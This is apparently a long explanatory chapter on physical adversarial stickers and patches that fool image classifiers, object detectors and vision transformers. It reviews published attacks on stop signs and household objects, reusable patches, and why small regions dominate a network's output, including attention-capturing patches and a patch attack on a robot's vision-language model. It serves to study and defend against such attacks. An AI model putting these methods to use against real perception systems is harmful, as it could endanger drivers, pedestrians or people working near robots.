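### Counting a success

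A classifier sometimes misreads an object that nobody has touched, and an attack should get no credit for that. Eykholt and colleagues therefore photographed the clean sign and the altered sign from the same distances and angles, and defined the success rate as

(views where the classifier reads the clean sign correctly and the altered sign as the target) ÷ (views where it reads the clean sign correctly)

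If the classifier labeled the clean sign correctly in 12 of 15 views and gave the altered sign the target label in 9 of those 12, the attack's success rate would be 75%.

The formula compares the sticker with a bare sign, so it ignores that a harmless sticker of the same size might also confuse the classifier by covering part of the object. In the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, an ordinary decal caused one program to miss the vehicle in 17.3% of views. This omission matters little when the classifier repeatedly labels a stop sign as one particular speed limit, since a random sticker would be unlikely to cause that, but it matters more for results that count any wrong label.

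### Tests on signs and household objects

Eykholt and colleagues trained two sign classifiers. LISA-CNN distinguishes 17 common American signs and labelled 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and labelled 95.7% correctly. For household objects, they used Inception v3. The table gives the number of views behind each result because percentages are less informative with so few views.

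| Object and pattern | Classifier | Target label | Target reported | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, full-size poster | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 15 of 15 |
| Stop sign, abstract-art stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 15 of 15 |
| Stop sign, graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | 11 of 15 |
| Stop sign, abstract-art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 13 of 15 |
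| Right-turn sign, altered arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 (73.33%) | 15 of 15 |
| Microwave, one sticker | Inception v3 | Phone | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9 of 10 |
| Coffee mug, one sticker | Inception v3 | Cash machine | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 14 of 14 |

The poster and the right-turn sign were complete printed signs, so only the other five rows describe sticker attacks. The 15 views of each sign ranged in distance from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and in angle from straight ahead to 60 degrees, but the views at 45 and 60 degrees were all from 5 feet, and those from 25 feet or more were all straight ahead.

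The abstract-art stickers succeeded in every view, but sometimes by a small margin. From 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31, compared with 0.79 and 0.05 from 15 feet straight ahead. The graffiti version failed only at 5 and 10 feet and worked in all seven views from farther away, so greater distance doesn't explain its failures. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that its regions may have been a poor match.

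For a test closer to real driving, the researchers fixed a phone to a car, started recording about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 miles an hour. They ran the classifiers on every tenth frame. LISA-CNN classified the clean sign correctly in every frame tested, but it classified the sign with abstract-art stickers as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of frames. GTSRB-CNN made the mistake the researchers intended in 87.5% of frames.

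Eykholt and colleagues don't say how many frames these percentages are based on. The smallest number that could give 84.8% is 33, with 28 successes, and the smallest that could give 87.5% is 8. Frames from the same drive also resemble each other, so the results are less precise than the decimal places suggest. Still, a majority vote over those frames would have classified the sign as a speed limit.

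The household objects are more like what the iCub sees. The microwave sticker worked from 2 to 10 feet (0.6 to 3 metres), failed at 15 and worked again at 20, where the classifier gave "phone" a confidence of only 0.31. The mug is small and curved, like the detergent bottle, and the researchers photographed it from 8 to 32 inches (20 to 81 centimetres). The classifier labelled the mug a cash machine in all eight photographs taken from up to 20 inches, but in only two of the six taken from farther away. It labelled the other four "pitcher".

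The classifier therefore misread the mug in every view, but calling a mug a pitcher is a much smaller mistake than calling it a cash machine. A robot sorting dishes might do nothing unusual with a mug it took for a pitcher. By contrast, when the classifier in Athalye and colleagues' tests didn't label the turtle a rifle, it often chose a label close to the attacker's target, such as revolver or holster.

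### Cropping by hand

In all of these tests, the researchers cropped each image by hand before classifying it, so that the sign was positioned as it was in the photographs they had used to compute the pattern. They later repeated the abstract-art sticker test with random crops that kept most of the sign. LISA-CNN then gave the target label in 70% of cases on average, down from 100%, and a wrong label of any kind in 90%. GTSRB-CNN gave the target label in 60% of cases, down from 80%, and a wrong label of any kind in 100%.

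The stickers still work under random cropping, but the attacker has much less control over which wrong label appears. The iCub crops images automatically and not to suit the attacker, so the lower rates under random cropping better indicate what a sticker on a bottle might do. An attacker who expected such crops could simulate a wider range of them, but the sticker would then need a stronger pattern. Researchers disagreed at the time about whether stickers also fool detectors, which have to find the sign in the whole scene.

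### Keeping a pattern effective across angles and distances

Later work has mostly focused on detectors, and researchers have tried to make patterns work at steeper angles and longer distances. In *AngleRoCL*, Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to draw the pattern instead of computing its pixels one by one. Given a prompt such as "a blue square stop sign", the generator produces a picture that a detector may detect as a stop sign, although no real stop sign looks like that.

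Most of these pictures worked only from the front, and asking in the prompt for visibility from all directions made the results worse. Ji and colleagues instead trained an artificial word, a list of numbers that the generator treats as part of the prompt. They adjusted those numbers until the generated pictures fooled a detector from nine simulated angles between −75 and 75 degrees. This is also expectation over transformation, but the program adjusts a word that works in many prompts instead of adjusting the picture directly.

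Researchers printed 25 pictures from each method on office paper, put them up by a road and photographed them from a fixed distance at 15 angles from −70 to 70 degrees. Averaged over five detectors, the artificial word raised the success rate of one existing method from 28.37% to 51.75% and that of another from 22.72% to 65.86%. Results varied widely between detectors. With the second method, the most easily fooled detector reported a stop sign in 89.60% of cases and the least easily fooled in 27.73%.

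An older patch, with its pixels optimised directly, scored 0% once printed. This is weaker evidence against older methods than it seems, because the same patch had averaged only 5.54% in image files. A separate experiment by Ji and colleagues is more useful. They also optimised pixels directly, and the resulting pictures did well at the angles and on the detector used in training, but poorly at other angles and on other detectors. These pictures make a detector report a sign where there is none, so they are not stickers in the sense used here, and the study did not test whether attaching one to an object would change that object's label.

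*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make patterns that still work at a distance, where a camera blends neighbouring dots. The program builds each pattern from small areas of a single colour and adjusts the borders between them during the search. The patterns hide people from a detector. In tests on image files, an older pattern cut the detector's average precision, a standard score for how well it finds objects, from 100 to 24.97, and the best new one cut it to 16.28. Simplifying a pattern into such areas after the search had finished made it weaker (30.64), so the search has to account for the blending from the start.

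In the laboratory, Bagley and colleagues showed the patterns on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, with the camera 2 to 9 metres away and up to 45 degrees to either side. The new patterns worked better than the older one at most distances. All of them tended to weaken as the camera moved away, though with some erratic jumps. Because the patterns were displayed on a screen rather than printed, these tests compare them fairly but leave out printing errors. The team did not report physical results against detectors other than the one used in training because those results were too poor.

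Other measurements also show that printed patches work less well from farther away. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that, across 540 phone images of a printed patch, a detector's average precision rose from 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres. The attack also weakened in stronger light. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports high success for a printed patch 24 centimetres wide, but at distances of around 1 to 1.5 metres and angles of up to 30 degrees. A robot handling objects works at about that range, so distance may not protect it as it protects a car.

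Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchPatch*, tested a stop-sign pattern that stays harmless until the attacker puts a traffic cone beside it or shines coloured light on it. With the cone in place, the pattern hid the sign from one detector in 95.1% of frames at 2 to 4 metres and in 50.5% at 8 to 10 metres. To test the coloured light, they printed a pattern 50 centimetres wide and filmed it from a wheeled robot. One colour was meant to hide the sign and another to make the detector report a traffic light. The table compares the results in image files with those for the printed pattern.

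| Detector | Chosen wrong label, files | Chosen wrong label, printed | Sign hidden, files | Sign hidden, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 91.8% | 60.2% | 95.6% | 98.9% |
| YOLOv5 | 75.4% | 58.8% | 91.2% | 96.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 85.1% | 69.2% | 90.6% | 96.1% |

Hiding the sign worked at least as well after printing, but the success rate for producing a chosen wrong label fell by 16 to 32 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the real light didn't match the simulated light, so printing may not have caused the drop. But the results from the flat printouts of Kurakin and colleagues, the distant views of the mug and the randomly cropped stop signs also indicate that, in the physical world, making a classifier give any wrong answer is easier than making it give a particular one.

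### Using the printer's real colours

Shrestha and colleagues object that researchers usually compute the printability score from a generic set of colours rather than from those of the printer they will use. They measured their own printer's colours and limited the design to those. This smaller, duller set sometimes weakened the attack and sometimes strengthened it. In simulation, the share of vehicles hidden from one program fell from 55.3% to 43.4%, while for another program it rose from 65.5% to 77.5%.

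To find out why, they computed patterns for sets of colours that differed in vividness or number. Neither property explained the result. Three sets with the same number of colours and similar brightness and vividness, but different hues, gave success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. So the hues a printer can make seem to matter, although the reason is unknown and each set had only one trial run.

They also printed their decals at reduced size, stuck them on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them. None of the attacks succeeded. They calculate from this that the true success rate is at most 13.3%, which corresponds to about 21 failures in a row at the usual 95% confidence level. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, which is below that limit, so the test was too small to show whether printing had ruined the pattern or it still worked as rarely as expected.

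## Reusable patches and why a small region can decide the label

An attacker has to design each of the stickers described so far for one particular object. A pattern that worked in any scene would be more useful, because one person could compute it and others could print it. Researchers have made such patterns. Some change the label while covering 2% of the picture and none of the main object. Researchers have also proposed several explanations of how so few pixels can outweigh all the others.

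### A patch for any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, trained a patch to make a classifier report "toaster" whatever else is in the picture. In each round, the program picks a random photograph, pastes the patch into it at a random position, size and rotation, and adjusts the patch's colours to make "toaster" more likely. It maximises the average, over photographs *x*, positions *l* and transformations *t*, of

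log P("toaster" | *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*))

The operation *A* resizes and rotates the patch *p*, then pastes it over the pixels of *x* at position *l*. The method is again expectation over transformation, except that each round changes the photograph as well as the view. A pattern that depends on one background would raise the probability in only a few photographs, so averaging favours patterns that work with any background.

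The team used five classifiers trained on ImageNet: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They trained one patch against all five and tested it on the same five. They trained other patches against a single classifier each and tested each patch on that classifier. For a black-box test, they trained a patch against four classifiers and tested it on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster. They tested each size of patch on 400 random photographs, at a random position in each.

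Brown and colleagues show the results only as curves, but *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) reports that a white-box patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. A patch disguised as a tie-dye peace sign had to cover about 35%.

The ordinary toaster picture was much less effective than the patches at getting the classifier to label a photograph "toaster". This is a useful control because a photograph with a toaster picture pasted into it does show a toaster, so that label would hardly be wrong. The patches must therefore do more than show the classifier a small toaster.

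For a physical test, the researchers photographed a banana and a notebook on a table. VGG16 labelled this photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. They then put the printed patch on the table and took another photograph, which VGG16 labelled "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch lay beside the banana and covered none of it, so it isn't a sticker in the sense used here.

Brown and colleagues also tried the printed patch on Demitasse, a phone application that recognises objects. The patch sometimes worked, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They suggest that this may be because they hadn't adapted the colours to the printer. That can't be the whole reason, since the patch that fooled VGG16 in the banana photograph was also printed. Unlike Demitasse, VGG16 was one of the five classifiers used to train the patch. An attacker can use the patch without knowing the scene, but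 the phone test gives little reason to think it works well against an unknown classifier.

### LaVAN

Karmon and colleagues wanted to know how small a patch could be if it only had to work in digital images. They attacked Inception v3 with a square of 42 by 42 pixels in an image of 299 by 299, about 2% of the area. They put it near the corners, where it was least likely to cover the main object. Like the iCub program, theirs works on the difference between two scores, raising the score of the target label and lowering the score of whichever label is currently highest.

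Karmon and colleagues got many of their results with patches that no printer could produce. In what they call the network domain, the program could give a pixel any value, including values brighter than white or darker than black. They compare this to shining a very bright torch into somebody's eye. In the image domain, the program clipped every value to the legal range after each step.

Their first patches were each made for one image and one position, and could use pixel values outside the valid range. The paper gives the number of trials inconsistently. It describes 100 combinations of image, target and position, then reports success in 79% of 110, and later in 75 of 100. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion. A more serious limitation is that moving a patch by a single pixel restored the original label with high confidence. A patch also failed on other images unless the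 researchers copied a wide border of the first image along with it.

They then trained reusable patches for 14 target labels, picking a random position and one of 100 training images in each round. They tested each patch by pasting it into the bottom right corner of 100 new images.

| Patch | Pixel values | Target label with at least 90% confidence | Target label ranked first | Original label lost |
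|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for one image | Illegal allowed | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Reusable | Illegal allowed | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Reusable | Legal only | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

The last row is the relevant one for a real sticker. A legal patch covering 2% of the image produced the chosen label in about three quarters of cases, though usually without high confidence.

The reusable patches with illegal values also worked when they were moved. Karmon and colleagues slid them across whole images, trying every second pixel, and found that the target label reached 90% confidence at 83% of positions on average. That is almost twice the 43% they found in the bottom right corner, and they don't explain the gap. Some of the other positions cover the main object, which would make the attack easier, and patches may also have less effect in a corner in this kind of network.

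LaVAN's reusable patches are robust to changes of position, although Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, describe LaVAN as lacking that robustness. Their description is true only of the patches made for one image.

The choice of target made a large difference. With legal patches, the average score for "baseball" was at least 0.80 for almost every kind of original object, while the score for "volcano" never passed 0.49. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a baseball is easy to recognise from local texture, whereas recognising a volcano depends on the overall shape of the scene, which a small square can't reproduce. Many of the patches had fur, eyes or other features of their targets. The original object also mattered. Nearly every patch worked poorly on pictures of academic gowns, and Karmon and colleagues don't explain why.

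### Is the patch more noticeable than real objects?

A photograph often shows several things, but in ImageNet only one label is correct. Brown and colleagues suggested that a classifier therefore has to learn to pick out the most prominent, or "salient", item, and that a patch could exploit this by being far more salient to the network than any real object.

Karmon and colleagues tested this idea by repairing the images. They took a picture of a killer whale that the classifier labeled a baseball because of their patch, and used the gradient to adjust pixels anywhere in the image until the classifier labeled it a killer whale again. If the patch were the most salient part of the image, most of the changes should fall inside it. They also tried adjusting the image to make the "baseball" label less likely, without aiming for any other label.

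Across 2,800 images with reusable patches, the 42 by 42 square with the strongest repairs overlapped the patch in at most 0.7% of cases when strength was measured by the largest change to any pixel. When strength was measured by the sum of the changes, the square overlapped the patch in about 0.1% of cases for patches with illegal values and about 5% for patches with legal values.

A square placed at random in such an image would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time. By one measure, the strongest repairs overlapped the legal patches about twice as often as chance would predict, and by the other, far less often. By both measures, the strongest repairs were almost always outside the patches.

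A gradient shows what a small change would do, not how much a region contributes, so Sharma and colleagues go too far in concluding that LaVAN invalidated Brown's explanation. Suppose a feature rises with the brightness of the patch up to a ceiling of 10. If the patch is much brighter than it needs to be to reach that ceiling, dimming it slightly makes no difference, so the gradient there is zero even though the patch supplies all 10 points. A program that follows the gradient would then repair the image by strengthening the whale instead.

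Maps of what a network responds to can also mislead when an attacker plans for them. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) describes reusable patches trained both to produce the target label and to keep the map's values low inside the patch. LaVAN's result is good evidence against the version of the salience idea in which the label is most sensitive to the patch's pixels. It doesn't rule out a version in which the patch produces the largest numbers inside the network.

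### Sensitive directions

A more general explanation is that a small change to a picture can cause a large change in a network's features. To test this on the iCub, Melis and colleagues altered each training image by a Euclidean distance of 10, once with random noise and once in the adversarial direction. They then measured how far the 4,096 deep features moved.

| Change to the image, length 10 | Average shift in deep features | Standard deviation |
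|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Adversarial noise | 2.386 | 0.386 |

A change of length 10, spread evenly over an image of 128 by 128 pixels, alters each value by about 0.05 levels out of 255, which is too little for an ordinary image file to record. Yet an adversarial change of that length moved the features about 108 times as far as a random one. Melis and colleagues conclude that the network violates the smoothness assumption that similar inputs should give similar features.

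The ratio alone doesn't establish that, because even a plain sum behaves this way. A score that adds up all 49,152 pixel values with weights of +1 or −1 changes by about 2,217 when noise of length 10 follows the signs of the weights. Random noise of the same length typically changes it by about 10, because most of its effects cancel. The ratio is 222, twice what the researchers measured, even though a sum has no irregularities. To judge whether a shift of 2.386 is large, we would need to know how far apart the features of a cup and a detergent bottle usually are, which the study doesn't report.

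The measurement confirms that a change's direction matters far more than its size, which helps explain why a small region can be enough. If every part of a picture were equally sensitive, a region covering a tenth of it would hold about 32% of the gradient's length, since 0.32 is the square root of 0.1. An attacker confined to that region would need a change about three times as long as one spread over the whole picture, rather than ten times. For a region covering 2%, the factor would be about seven. A sticker can easily make a change that large, because it may change each of its pixels by 100 levels or more.

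However, Melis and colleagues made these measurements with full-image perturbations, so applying the results to stickers is an inference.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes that the sensitive directions result from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Strengthening one feature slightly strengthens others that overlap with it, and an attacker can combine many of these side effects. The paper compares the active features in original, attacked and randomly noisy images, but it averages over all parts of each image, so the comparison doesn't isolate one region's contribution.

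### How far a small region reaches

Most of the classifiers in these tests are convolutional networks. Each feature in such a network depends on a small window of the layer below, which depends on a slightly larger window of the layer below that, and so on down to the pixels. A feature's receptive field is the area of the picture that can affect it.

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) examines how a patch's influence depends on the network's receptive fields, the areas of the input that each local feature draws on. The last layer of ResNet-50 produces a grid of local features, which the network averages before it picks a label. Each feature has a receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels, larger than a standard 224 by 224 image, so a patch anywhere in the image can affect most of the grid.

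Xiang and colleagues applied the final classifier separately to each position in the grid to see what label that position would give alone. They compared clean images with images in which a patch covered 3% of the pixels. ImageNette is a ten-label subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 is a collection of very small pictures.

| Image collection | Wrong local labels, clean | Wrong local labels, with patch | Wrong final label, with patch |
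|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.9% | 84.4% | 99.9% |
| ImageNette | 15.3% | 56.4% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 67.0% | 95.5% |

On ImageNette, a patch covering 3% of the image made an extra 41% of the local labels wrong, so it affected much more of the grid than its own area. But this spread alone doesn't explain why the final label was wrong almost every time, since about 44% of the local labels were still correct on average.

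The 483-pixel figure also overstates the reach of each local feature. Xiang and colleagues note that a feature depends much more on the centre of its receptive field than on the edges, so a patch near the edge has little effect on it. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) builds on earlier work showing that this influence falls off like a bell curve. The curve's width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number.

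### Abnormally large feature values

Xiang and colleagues also found a second reason, which is that patches produce extremely large values in the local features they reach. Such values can easily skew an average. Suppose eight of nine positions each give 5 points to "dog" and none to "toaster", while the ninth, under the patch, gives 60 points to "toaster" and none to "dog". The averages are 4.4 for "dog" and 6.7 for "toaster", so "toaster" scores higher even though eight of the nine positions favor "dog".

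Yu and colleagues worked out how large the values have to be. At each position, the network has a list of features, which can be treated as an arrow with a length and a direction. The patch changes these arrows. For the target to win after averaging, the changes have to outweigh the evidence for the true label over the whole grid. If the patch's changes point in the best possible direction, the condition is roughly

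√2 × (average length of the changes) > average length of the clean features

The average change must then be at least 0.71 times the average clean length. But the bell curve concentrates the changes around the patch. With the curve width that Yu and colleagues measured for ResNet-50, the largest change must be at least 2.2 times the average clean length.

This derivation assumes that the clean features point perfectly towards the true label and that the patch is as efficient as it can be. Yu and colleagues admit that neither is usually true, so 2.2 is an estimate, not a proven minimum. It still fitted the data well. When they pasted LaVAN-style patches covering 5% of the image at random positions, the largest change exceeded 2.2 times the average clean length in 99.2% of the images. The average ratio at the patch also rose through four successive stages of ResNet-50, from 1.05 to 1.80, 2.98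 and 3.39.

Large values accompany successful attacks. To test whether they also cause the wrong label, Yu and colleagues added steps throughout the network that shorten any feature vector longer than 1.1 times the average, then computed new patches against the altered network. ResNet-50's accuracy under attack rose from 0.3% to about 60%, with patches made by either Brown's method or LaVAN's. Inception v3 improved by almost as much. Large values therefore cause much of the effect, at least in these networks, but not all of it, because the altered ResNet-50 was still more accurate on clean images (73.3%) than under attack.

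Two further tests are relevant to a sticker made for a single object. A patch four times as wide as it was high spread its influence more widely, and limiting the values helped slightly less, as expected from the explanation. The altered network's accuracy was 50.6% against patches made for one image, which could still be moved around in it, and 58.3% against fully reusable patches under the same limit. The derivation assumes that a patch has to work on any image, so it doesn't explain why the limit helps so much against a patch made for one image, and Yu and colleagues say they don't know why.

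These results also help explain the dispute over salience. Patches computed by LaVAN's method attract few of the repairs in a gradient test, but they produce unusually long features at their location. These findings are compatible because the gradient test measures how much a small change would matter, while feature length measures how much the patch contributes. Brown's idea still holds in the second sense. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) reports the same pattern in a face recogniser, where maps of the last feature layer show nearly all the activity at the patch, though this evidence consists of example images.

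The averaging matters even when an attack covers the whole picture. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) follows a targeted full-image attack step by step as it pushes a picture towards the label "sombrero". The attack flipped the local labels at particular positions until those positions dominated the average, rather than shifting the entire grid evenly.

But the explanation doesn't cover every network in which patches work. VGG16, which labelled the banana photograph "toaster", gives each grid position its own weights in its late layers instead of averaging the grid. CaffeNet, which supplies the iCub's features, does the same. A large value can still have a large effect after weighting, but Yu's derivation doesn't apply to these two networks, and none of these tests used the iCub's network.

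### Attention in vision transformers

Many newer systems use vision transformers instead of convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square tiles, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each tile into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, a calculation called attention updates each token with information from the others.

For each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with every token's key, which gives a similarity score *s* for each. The weight that the token gives to tile *j* is

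exp(*s*ⱼ) ÷ (sum of exp(*s*) over all tiles)

The token's output is the average of all the values, using these weights. Suppose there are 196 tiles, all with a score of 0 except one with a score of 4. That tile gets about 22% of the weight. If its score rises to 8, it gets about 94%, and the other 195 tiles share the remaining 6%. In a transformer, unlike in a convolutional network, one tile can affect every other tile in a single layer.

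In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared DeiT vision transformers with convolutional networks of similar size. They trained both networks in each pair identically, because they had found that training details could change the results considerably. They then attacked images that both networks classified correctly and measured the share each network got wrong.

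| Tiles replaced by an adversarial patch | ResNet-50 fooled | DeiT-small fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.5% of the image) | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4 | 87.2% | 100% |

Ordinary damage, such as noise or blur, reversed the order. When it affected 32 tiles, ResNet-50 got 3.7% of the images wrong and DeiT-small got 1.8% wrong. DeiT-small, the transformer, tended to give damaged tiles little weight, whereas adversarial patches caused it to shift weight towards them.

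Gu and colleagues also repeated a version of LaVAN's gradient test. On ResNet-50, a patch covering 0.51% of the image received 0.42% of the total gradient, slightly less than its share of the area. On DeiT-small, it received 1.98%, about four times its share. Even by this measure, Brown's explanation therefore fits transformers better, though most of the gradient was still outside the patch.

Three other results connect this weakness to attention. Dividing the similarity scores by a number greater than 1 spreads the weights more evenly, and changes of this kind made the transformers harder to fool. In the example above, dividing by 2 would turn the score of 8 back into 4 and cut the tile's weight from 94% to 22%. MLP-Mixer, a network that also uses tiles but has no attention, was fooled in 31.36% of cases, about the same as ResNet-50. Swin, a transformer whose tiles attend only to nearby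 tiles, was as robust as the convolutional networks. The Mixer and Swin results are weaker evidence than the first result because these networks also differ from DeiT in other ways.

Position also affected the two kinds of network differently. Patches fooled the convolutional networks most often near the centre of the image, even when the researchers chose pictures with the main object in a corner. They suspect that central pixels affect more of the network's features. This might explain part of LaVAN's lower success in the corner. The transformers were about equally vulnerable everywhere. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) points out that most tests use one fixed position, which could favour one kind of network over another.

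A patch made for a transformer has a practical weakness because the tiles form a fixed grid, and somebody holding a bottle can't line a sticker up with it. When Gu and colleagues shifted patches by one pixel, the rate at which they fooled DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to about 0.3%. With a shift of exactly one tile, the rate was about 8%. In a more realistic test, they computed patches for random positions that could straddle several tiles. These fooled DeiT-small in 47.9% of cases, still more than the 30.6% for ResNet-50 with a patch of the same size.

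### Patches designed to capture attention

Gu and colleagues used an ordinary attack, which is optimized only to change the label. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) found that such attacks make poor use of attention. A patch can affect a layer by changing the values that tokens pass on or by changing the attention weights. In the networks the researchers examined, the gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values, because the exponential formula flattens out when the weights are close to 0 or 1. An attack that follows the gradient therefore mainly changes the values.

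One version of the attack adds a second goal: raising the similarity between the patch's key and the queries of other tokens. This can be easy in a trained network. Queries often form one cluster and keys another, some distance away, so a patch whose key is close to the query cluster becomes the best match for nearly all the queries.

Lovisotto and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a 16-by-16-pixel patch in the top left corner. The table shows the accuracy that remained under the attack. In this version, the second goal applied only to the query of the class token, an extra token that collects evidence for the final label.

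| Classifier | Patch size | No patch | Ordinary patch | Patch that also targets attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.5% | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-B | 0.5% | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, larger images | 0.17% | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 0.5% | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, larger images | 0.17% | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

Attention clearly matters for ViT-B with larger images, where targeting it removed most of the accuracy left after the ordinary patch. For DeiT-B, the ordinary patch caused nearly all the loss. The researchers acknowledge that placing the patch in the corner may also make ResNet-50 look more robust than it is, because a patch in the centre could reduce its accuracy more.

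Their clearest result comes from DETR, which finds and labels objects in a picture. A patch covering less than 0.64% of the image lowered one version's average precision from 54.41 to 31.76 with an ordinary attack, and to 2.07 when the attack also targeted attention. The patch sat in a corner, and the researchers excluded detections that mostly overlapped it, so the losses were among objects elsewhere. In nine of twelve combinations of patch size and DETR version, an attack that targeted only attention, not the detector's output, did more damage than the ordinary attack.

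Brown and colleagues expected a toaster patch to make a detector report a toaster at the patch without affecting the rest of the picture. That may still be true of a toaster patch, but a detector with this kind of attention gives no general protection to objects away from the patch.

Researchers have since found the same shift in a robot. *DRIFT* (2026) examines a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The attack patch covered 3.5% of the image tokens. Without the patch, 1.7% of the attention from the word "bowl" to the image went to that area. With it, the share rose to 28–33% during the first three steps of a failed attempt to pick up the bowl. The measurement doesn't separate the effect of this shift from the patch's other effects.

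This kind of capture depends on the network's design. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) explains that in deformable attention, which some newer detectors use, each token attends to only a few selected places, so no single tile can attract all of them. Attackers have got around this by using one patch to redirect nearby tokens towards a second patch. *Corrupting Attention* also describes an attack that disturbs attention without a patch, by making faint changes across the full image.

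Transformers are not always the weaker choice. *Patch-Fool* (2022) found them more vulnerable than convolutional networks to its own attack, but variants of that attack suggested that which type is more vulnerable depends on how many pixels in a tile change and by how much. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) combined patches with ordinary image noise. The robustness of ResNet-50 fell from 60.85% with a patch alone to 12.49% with added impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels very bright or dark. Two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny, kept most of their robustness. A robot's camera produces some noise, so this result could matter as much in practice as the tests without added noise.

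### Large values without an attacker

Vision transformers sometimes produce tokens with abnormally large values on ordinary pictures. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces these values to particular neurons and describes earlier work in which such tokens appeared in uninformative parts of an image and received a disproportionate share of attention. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) reduced attention from image tokens to the class token in DINOv2, a large model. The length of the abnormal token fell from 478.40 to 53.12, while ordinary tokens shortened by only 10% to 16%.

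An adversarial patch might exploit the same mechanism, since it also produces a token that attracts attention from across the image, but neither of these studies attacks a network. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that adversarial attacks changed the largest values in several big transformers, though it doesn't show this for patches. Its results also don't point to a simple cause. Extra learned tokens, added to make the models more robust, returned the largest values to normal in DINOv2 but seemed to increase them in OpenCLIP.

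## Stickers compared with perturbations of the whole image

The iCub program can compute a full-image perturbation, which changes every pixel slightly, or a sticker, which changes a few pixels a lot. The sticker is much easier to use in the physical world, because anyone can put a label on a bottle, while shifting every colour in a robot's view by two levels is close to impossible.

### Adding to a picture and covering part of it

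*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) computes patterns of both kinds against CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Two short formulas capture the difference:

full-image perturbation: *x*′ = *x* + *δ*

patch: *x*′ = *m* · *Δ* + (1 − *m*) · *x*

Here *x* is the original picture, *δ* is the faint pattern, *Δ* is the patch's pattern, and *m* is the mask of ones and zeros. Suppose a pixel value is 87 in one picture and 140 in another. A perturbation of +2 changes these to 89 and 142, while a patch with a value of 200 changes both to 200. The attacker therefore knows the pixel values in the patched area. With a full-image perturbation, the final colours depend on the original ones, including those of a background the attacker may never have seen.

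Both stickers and perturbations of the whole image can be designed to work on more than one picture. *X-Transfer Attacks* presents reusable patterns of both kinds, and *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) had already trained classifiers to withstand both.

### A linear example

A picture the size of the iCub's crop has 49,152 values, and a sticker covering 2% of it covers about 983 of them. If a score gives every value a weight of 1, changing every value in the picture by 2 levels moves the score about as far as changing the sticker's values by 100 levels.

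| | Whole picture | Sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 49,152 | 983 |
| Largest change | 2 | 100 |
| Sum of the changes | 98,304 | 98,300 |
| Euclidean length | 443 | 3,135 |

The sticker's change has a Euclidean length about 7.1 times (√50) that of the full-image change, because it concentrates the same total change in a fiftieth of the values. A limit on Euclidean length therefore favours the full-image attack.

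A change of 100 levels is also close to the most that an attacker can count on, because values can't exceed 255 or fall below 0. A value of 180, for example, can rise by only 75. If the original values are spread evenly over that range, they can move about 127 levels on average in a given direction, so a sticker covering less than about 1.6% of this picture couldn't match the 2-level change.

Real classifiers weight some pixels more than others. If each value under the sticker has five times the weight of a value elsewhere, the sticker needs a change of about 22 levels to match the full-image attack, and its change is about 1.5 times as long as the full-image one. If each value under the sticker has a fifth of the weight, it needs a change of 492 levels, which is more than a pixel's full range. For the iCub's detergent bottle, the change confined to the label was about 7.7 times as long as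 the full-image one. In a linear model, that ratio would mean the label held about 1.7% of the sum of the squared weights.

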